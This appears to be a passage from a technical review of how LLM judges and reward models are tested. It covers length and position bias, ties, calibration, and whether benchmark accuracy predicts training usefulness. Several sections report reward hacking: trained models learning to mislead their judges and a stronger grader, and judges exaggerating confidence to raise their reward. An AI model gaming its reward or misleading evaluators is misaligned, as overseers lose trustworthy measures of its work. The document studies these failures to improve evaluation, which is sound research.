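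Wilson and colleagues compared random label flips with flips based on response length, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right. The table gives their estimate of how closely the direction of the resulting update matches that of the update from true labels. A value of 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

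| Labels flipped, about | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Errors in majority-vote labels behaved like the random errors. On all five solvers measured, updates from majority votes and from true labels pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error.

True labels still improved the solver more than majority-vote labels did. Over 20 steps, the share of MATH-500 problems on which the solver's majority answer was right rose from 74.7 to 84.5 per cent with true labels, but only to 77.2 per cent with majority-vote labels. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors accumulated across steps slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their 20-step run was too short to show the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw after several hundred steps.

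They recommend labels from the current model, because fixed labels from the original model produced much less of the correct update. Shafayat's team, however, found that fixed labels worked about as well and were more stable. Current labels may be better early in training and more dangerous later, but neither experiment tests this directly.

A judge's errors are less likely to cancel out, because known biases, such as favouring long answers or the first position, push its verdicts in the same direction on pair after pair. Having only two possible verdicts makes this worse. If a solver is right 30 per cent of the time and no single wrong answer appears more than 10 per cent of the time, the correct answer wins the vote. If a judge is right 30 per cent of the time on a pair, the wrong verdict gets the other 70 per cent and usually wins. Fang and colleagues suggest turning open questions into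 multiple-choice ones so that majority voting can apply, but this would give up some of the protection that scattered wrong answers provide.

### Why adding more judges may not help

Replacing a model's own vote with another model's verdict reduces the risk that the model in training merely confirms its own beliefs. *JURY-RL* notes that this can also transfer the other judge's biases to that model. A panel of judges helps if their errors are independent. If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is right 78.4 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70 per cent when they always make the same mistakes.

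Yue and Vance found that four judges from different developers all doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia. When the judges were strict enough to teach a solver to abstain, they rejected most of these answers. Across PopQA, one of the question sets, when any one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time.

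A majority vote of five judges repeated their shared error of rejecting correct answers about the capitals of former states. Only twelve of the 750 training questions were about such capitals and already answered correctly by the solver, and the panel rejected ten or eleven of those answers. After training, the two solvers refused to name 85 and 95 per cent of the other former capitals they had known. Solvers trained on their own votes refused only 9 and 11 per cent. Because the judges were frozen, the experiment shows that judges can agree on a wrong verdict, but it doesn't test whether they learn to do so.

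Rewarding judges for agreeing with one another would also reward them for learning the same mistakes. Suppose a judge, based on the contents of two answers, assigns a probability of 0.6 to the shorter one being better, but a probability of 0.8 to another judge choosing the longer one. If agreement earns 1 and disagreement earns 0, choosing the longer answer earns 0.8 on average and choosing the shorter one earns 0.2. The judge therefore earns the most by predicting the other judge's bias and ignoring its own assessment.

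Research on how to reward reports that nobody can check, known as peer prediction, offers a partial remedy. A developer can reward two judges with the rate at which their verdicts match on the same pair, minus the rate at which they match on different pairs. Two judges that always output "first" match every time in both cases, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Two perfect judges match every time on the same pair and half the time on different pairs, if the order within each pair is random, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

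Two judges that always choose the longer answer also earn 0.5, because their verdicts vary from pair to pair just as perfect judges' verdicts do. Adding more judges with the same bias does not change this. To reward the perfect judges more, a developer needs some pairs in which the longer answer is worse and the correct verdict is known from a source other than the judges.

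## How can one tell better judgement from a better score?

To tell good judgement from a shortcut, developers need test pairs on which the two lead to different verdicts. Accuracy on new pairs from the same source as the training pairs can't distinguish them, because the shortcut works on both sets.

The table shows the percentage scores that some simple rules would get on four such tests and on ordinary pairs, where the longer answer again wins 65 per cent of the time. A quality edit makes the better answer worse than the other without changing its length, so the verdict should change. A length edit makes the shorter answer longer than the other without changing its quality, so the verdict should stay the same. The ties are pairs of equally good answers of different lengths. The judge is allowed to declare a tie on any pair.

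| Rule | Ordinary pairs | Pairs of equal length | Quality edits noticed | Length edits ignored | Ties recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judgement | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 65 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the first answer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Always declares a tie | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

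A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict however the answers' lengths are edited, and one that always declares a tie gets a perfect score in two columns. A judge's score therefore means little unless the judge does well on several of these tests.

### Pairs matched on length and style

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured how well predictors using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, could match the labels in public benchmarks. On pairs they hadn't been trained on, where guessing would match 50 per cent, the predictors matched 62.4 per cent of the labels in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, 67.4 per cent of the human votes in MT-Bench, and 54.7 per cent of the labels in RM-Bench.

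RewardBench's designers tried to remove the length cue by keeping preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones. This reversed the cue. Picking the shorter answer is right on 59.7 per cent of the pairs, so a judge that had learned to favour brevity would score above chance.

Such rules do no better than chance when both answers have the same length and formatting, but this test doesn't show how strongly a judge relies on those cues when they are present. RM-Bench addresses this by presenting each pair in several combinations of styles. Suppose a judge is right 90 per cent of the time when the better answer is longer and 60 per cent when it is shorter. Its accuracy over equal numbers of both is a respectable 75 per cent, but the 30-point difference shows that it favours longer answers. The same comparison would reveal the reverse shortcut, which a judge may have learned from Zhou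 and Huang's extra training pairs.

Matching exposes only the cues that developers think to match. It also doesn't expose position bias, which has to be measured with position-consistent accuracy. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added citations and source labels to one of two answers with the same content. On HotpotQA questions, GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 85.8 per cent of the time, although it could have declared a tie. Extra length alone didn't account for the effect, so a test matched only on length would have missed the cause.

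### Edits to quality and edits to appearance

Editing one answer gives a more direct test, because developers know what changed. Chen's team tested whether seven judges could tell when scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits made a claim too broad, for instance by extending a finding about one group to everyone. Others made it too strong, for instance by deleting "may". A separate set changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Three people who didn't know which version was edited decided whether each edit changed what the claim asserted, so the judges were compared with people rather than with another model.

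The judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of the edits to appearance, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the edits to quality. Llama 4 Scout was among the most stable, at 97.9 per cent, and the least sensitive, at 9.3 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly less stable, at 91.7 per cent, but changed its verdict after 56.1 per cent of the quality edits, so a developer choosing between the two on stability alone would have picked the worse judge.

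The judges also noticed some kinds of quality edit more often than others. They noticed 38.3 per cent of the claims that had become too broad and 26.2 per cent of those that had become too strong. They noticed deleted hedges least often, at 21.0 per cent.

These rates depend on how Chen and colleagues turned each judge's grades into verdicts. They chose a cut-off for each judge that kept stability at 90 per cent or above. A looser cut-off would have raised sensitivity but lowered stability. Coarse grading may also explain some of the missed edits.

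The high stability figure does not measure the effect of length. The researchers first included edits that only added words, but dropped them because the annotators couldn't agree whether the longer sentence still made the same claim. This is a general problem with edits to appearance, since padding often adds a small claim.

Choosing answers by length fails on quality edits, which introduce flaws into an answer but keep its length about the same. These edits don't test whether a judge can detect other kinds of flaws. They can also reward a judge for spotting traces of the editing, especially if the same procedure produced the judge's training pairs. A judge trained on answers to altered instructions, as J1 was, needs a test whose worse answers have some other defect.

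### Items known to be ties

Equally good answers are a natural test for a judge trained with a decisiveness bonus. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses pairs for which the right verdict is always a tie, and defines bias as

bias = share of verdicts for the answer with the cue − share of verdicts for the other answer.

Developers can measure position bias, where the cue is coming first, by giving the judge two identical answers. The bias is the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second. If a judge picks the first answer 40 per cent of the time, the second 10 per cent and a tie otherwise, its bias is 0.30. A judge that picks each answer half of the time has a bias of 0 even though it never declares a tie, so developers should also report the share of ties.

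The share of equal pairs that a judge recognises as ties also depends on the prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five judges recognised 82 to 94 per cent of equal pairs under one prompt, 71 to 84 per cent under another, and none under a prompt that forced a choice. A developer needs to check that the judge could declare a tie before attributing a lack of ties to training.

Judges that give scores need a different version of the test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A judge's result depends partly on whether it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones.

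Suppose a judge scores two correct answers, "red" and "green", 8 and 7, and a wrong answer, "brown", 3. It passes both parts of the test, because the correct answers rank above the wrong one and the gap of 4 between "green" and "brown" exceeds the spread of 1 between the correct answers. If it instead scores them 10, 5 and 3, the order is still acceptable, but the spread of 5 exceeds the gap of 2. A margin bonus could produce this kind of arbitrary preference for one correct answer over another without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.1 per cent at telling relevant answers from irrelevant ones, but 67.2 per cent on these questions.

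A judge can pass the test by declaring too many ties, so Zhao and colleagues also used 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but one left out or weakened a step of the supporting argument. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. As the instructions to ignore citations became firmer, the judges stopped favouring citations but also declared more of these unequal pairs tied. Their accuracy on clear errors stayed at 93.0 per cent or higher, so a test that used only clear errors would not have revealed the problem. A judge rewarded for recognising ties might also learn to declare too many.

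Zhao and colleagues had more success when the judge worked in two separate steps. It first rewrote both answers in a common form without citations, and then compared them. It chose the better answer in 96.5 to 100 per cent of these comparisons.

A judge can give two answers the same score even when it can distinguish between them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 different scores and gave identical scores to 67 per cent of pairs. When GPT-5 compared pairs directly and was allowed to declare a tie, it nearly always chose one of the answers, which recovered information that the coarse scores had hidden.

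### Labels from another source

A judge can learn the preferences of whoever labelled its training data. If it was trained on human votes, a developer can test it on answers that a program has checked or specialists have judged. A judge that learned voters' preference for longer answers will do worse on these tests unless the new labels also favour length.

The surface predictors in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* suggest that such shortcuts are often specific to one dataset. Only two of the twenty possible transfers between benchmarks used comparable labels. In those two, the predictor's agreement with the new labels was 0.16 and 0.11 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), far below its agreement on the benchmark it came from.

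A judge's overall agreement rate doesn't show which pairs it gets wrong. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that three of four judges favoured longer answers while the fourth didn't, and warns that accuracy against human preferences can obscure such differences.

New labels can't expose a judge's errors if the labeller makes the same ones. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 harmful responses as safe. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier from another developer, also missed 15 of them, but would have missed only about three if the two models' errors were independent. If a developer had used Llama-Guard-3 to label the test, half of these 30 mistakes would have counted as correct.

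### Splitting the Brier score

These tests concern the verdict. To test stated confidence, developers often use the Brier score, but it combines several properties that training can change separately. Sort the verdicts into groups with the same stated confidence. Let w be a group's share of all verdicts, c its stated confidence, a its accuracy, and A the accuracy over all groups. Then

average Brier score = Σ w(c − a)² − Σ w(a − A)² + A(1 − A).

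The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration despite its name, so lower is better. The second, resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and higher is better because it lets a developer pick out the verdicts to trust. The third, uncertainty, depends in weather forecasting on how often it rains, which the forecaster can't change. For a judge, the outcome is whether its own verdict is right, so uncertainty falls as accuracy rises above 50 per cent.

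The next example is a calculation, not a published experiment. It uses the earlier calibrated judge, whose belief is 0.6 on half of its pairs and 0.9 on the other half. When the reward is the negative Brier score plus a decisiveness bonus with L = 0.2, this judge reports 0.8 and 1.0. The last column shows a judge that reports its beliefs honestly and has improved from 60 to 65 per cent correct on the harder half.

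| | Honest reports | Exaggerated reports | Better judge, honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.0156 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1744 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.190 | 0.159 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Training reward | −0.065 | −0.030 | −0.049 |

Exaggeration raises the training reward from −0.065 to −0.030 without improving a single verdict, and the Brier score gets worse. It also earns a higher reward than the real improvement in the last column. In the decomposition, reliability worsens but resolution is unchanged, so the developer could still recalibrate the reports. With a bonus of 0.4, both reports would reach 1.0 and resolution would fall to zero, which recalibration can't repair.

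Resolution can fall even when a judge improves. This happens in the last column because accuracy on the hard pairs has moved closer to accuracy on the easy ones. Resolution is most informative when comparing judges with the same accuracy.

Small samples make a well-calibrated judge look miscalibrated. If a judge reports 0.6 confidence and its true accuracy is 0.6, the squared gap between its confidence and its measured accuracy over 50 verdicts still averages 0.6 × 0.4 / 50 = 0.0048 by chance.

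Good calibration doesn't show whether a judge's errors favour one kind of bad answer. On a set with human labels, Jev had an expected calibration error of 0.014, compared with 0.049 and 0.056 for two open safety classifiers. But all 30 of its confident errors were harmful responses that it passed, and the set contained 267 harmful responses. If a judge reports 0.97 confidence on 1,000 verdicts and gets 30 wrong, it is perfectly calibrated whether those errors are scattered or all favour the same kind of bad answer. In the second case, a model trained on its verdicts could learn to exploit the consistent error.

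### Using the judge to train another model

A fixed test contains answers that nobody optimised to please the judge being tested. When training uses the judge's verdicts as a reward, the model learns to produce more of the answers that the judge overrates. The hardest test of a judge is therefore to train a model on its verdicts and have a stronger grader assess the model's answers. If the judge's scores rise while the grader's fall, the model has exploited the judge's mistakes.

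*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight reasoning model, as the reference judge for this test. gpt-oss-120b scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce its scores. Each Qwen3 judge then provided the rewards for training other models, and gpt-oss-120b graded the trained models.

Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges were first trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then trained with GRPO on a reward that decreased as the squared distance between their score and gpt-oss-120b's increased. For these judges, GRPO mainly reduced unusable outputs, from 5–10 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Two other reasoning judges were trained with GRPO alone.

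For each judge, the table shows how well it agreed with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) and what grades gpt-oss-120b gave, by the end of training, to the models the judge had rewarded.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Final grades of the models it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each question | 89.7 | Low |
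| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by only 0.8 points on fixed answers but had opposite results when used as rewards. The two judges trained with GRPO alone are the closest match to pure label-rewarded training, and models learned to exploit both.

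The high grades were misleading too. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the model consistently misled the judge instead of answering well. Its outputs also misled gpt-oss-120b, even after the researchers added rules to the grading prompt. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the model scored 89.6 per cent, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2.

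A likely explanation is that the judges had learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Training then favoured outputs that both the judges and gpt-oss-120b overrated, and comparing the two couldn't reveal this. The stronger grader in this test should therefore not be the source of the judge's training labels, and people should read some of the outputs.

### Does a more capable judge resist for longer?

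Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, using frozen judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Wang measured each judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct solution higher than a random incorrect one. The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model that initially solved 33 per cent of held-out problems.

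| Judge | AUC at the start | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Judges with higher AUC tended to be fooled less. Over twelve combinations of model and judge, the rank correlation between AUC and how thoroughly the model came to fool the judge was −0.69 (95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14). But AUC is only a rough guide. Three judges in the table with AUCs between 0.829 and 0.844 later accepted from 76 to 89 per cent of wrong solutions.

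Wang also trained the models on the correct answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter model ended at 32 per cent, so the judges didn't cause its failure to improve, though they probably caused the falls to 9 and 21 per cent. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 points with correct answers (interval 1.3 to 9.6) and no more than 4 points with any judge.

None of these judges had been trained on verdicts, and none wrote out its reasoning. Wang limits the result to untrained judges and notes that other researchers found that models could exploit even accurate mathematics verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones.

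### Validating a probabilistic judge

Lee and colleagues propose testing a judge before and during its use as a reward. The developer first fixes the question the judge will answer and the confidence above which its verdicts count as reliable, then checks for one-sided errors on human-labeled responses. During a training run, the developer uses separate reference judges to track the harmful responses that the judge confidently passes. Finally, people check a sample of responses from the end of training.

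During the training run, the developer has to measure both how many harmful responses the judge confidently passes and what share of all harmful responses these make up. Suppose harmful responses fall from 10 to 2 per cent of all responses, and those the judge confidently passes fall from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent. The judge now confidently passes 25 per cent of harmful responses instead of 15, but it passes only a third as many as before. A developer who measured only the share might conclude that the model was exploiting the judge.

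Something close to this happened when Lee's team trained models on Jev's probabilities. The amount of confidently passed harm fell in all eleven runs, clearly in seven, while its share usually rose. In the main run with a Llama model, the amount fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent of responses to harmful prompts.

When the researchers instead rewarded the Llama model with 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the amount rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points in two runs. The judge was the same, but this reward is the same for a probability of 0.49 as for one of 0.01. Success rates of attacks on HarmBench, an outside safety test, still fell from 28.7 to about 16.5 per cent, so someone who checked only that benchmark would have approved the reward.

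The human check showed that the reference judge was also unreliable. Among the responses that Jev confidently passed and the reference judge flagged, people considered only 13.3 per cent harmful. They also judged ten responses harmful that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. But the two annotators never agreed that any of the ten was harmful, so these may be borderline cases more than clear failures of the judges.

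A new version of the judge requires new checks. Rescoring 4,324 responses with an updated Jev cost 14 cents. The new version agreed with the old one on more than 98 per cent of each dataset and still had 29 confident misses, down from 30.

### How well does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness as a reward?

The answer depends on how a developer uses the reward. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 selection, where the reward model picks one of sixteen responses from a fixed model. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of the selected responses (r = 0.87).

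Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for training with PPO and found that the benchmark identified the poor ones but barely separated the rest. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 per cent gave similar results. Some with the highest scores gave little or no improvement because their base model differed from that of the model being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for a good reward but not sufficient.

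Selecting the best of a model's samples tests a judge less severely than training does, because the judge sees only answers that the model already tends to write. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the judge mistakes for excellence. A set of sixteen samples contains such an answer only about 1.6 per cent of the time. In training, these answers earn the highest reward whenever they appear, so they become more common. The mistake would hardly change the judge's score on a benchmark of ordinary answers.

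Other comparisons also found that accuracy is a weak guide to training results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce a better model, and that resistance to reward hacking mattered more. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of three benchmarks had rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. The two judges that Lai and colleagues compared had similar accuracy but opposite effects on the models trained with them.

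A high correlation between benchmark accuracy and PPO results across many reward models can come mostly from the difference between poor models and decent ones. A developer usually chooses among a few good candidates, and among these the PPO results show little relation to benchmark accuracy. Benchmarks can rule out weak judges, but choosing among the rest requires short training runs scored by an independent grader.
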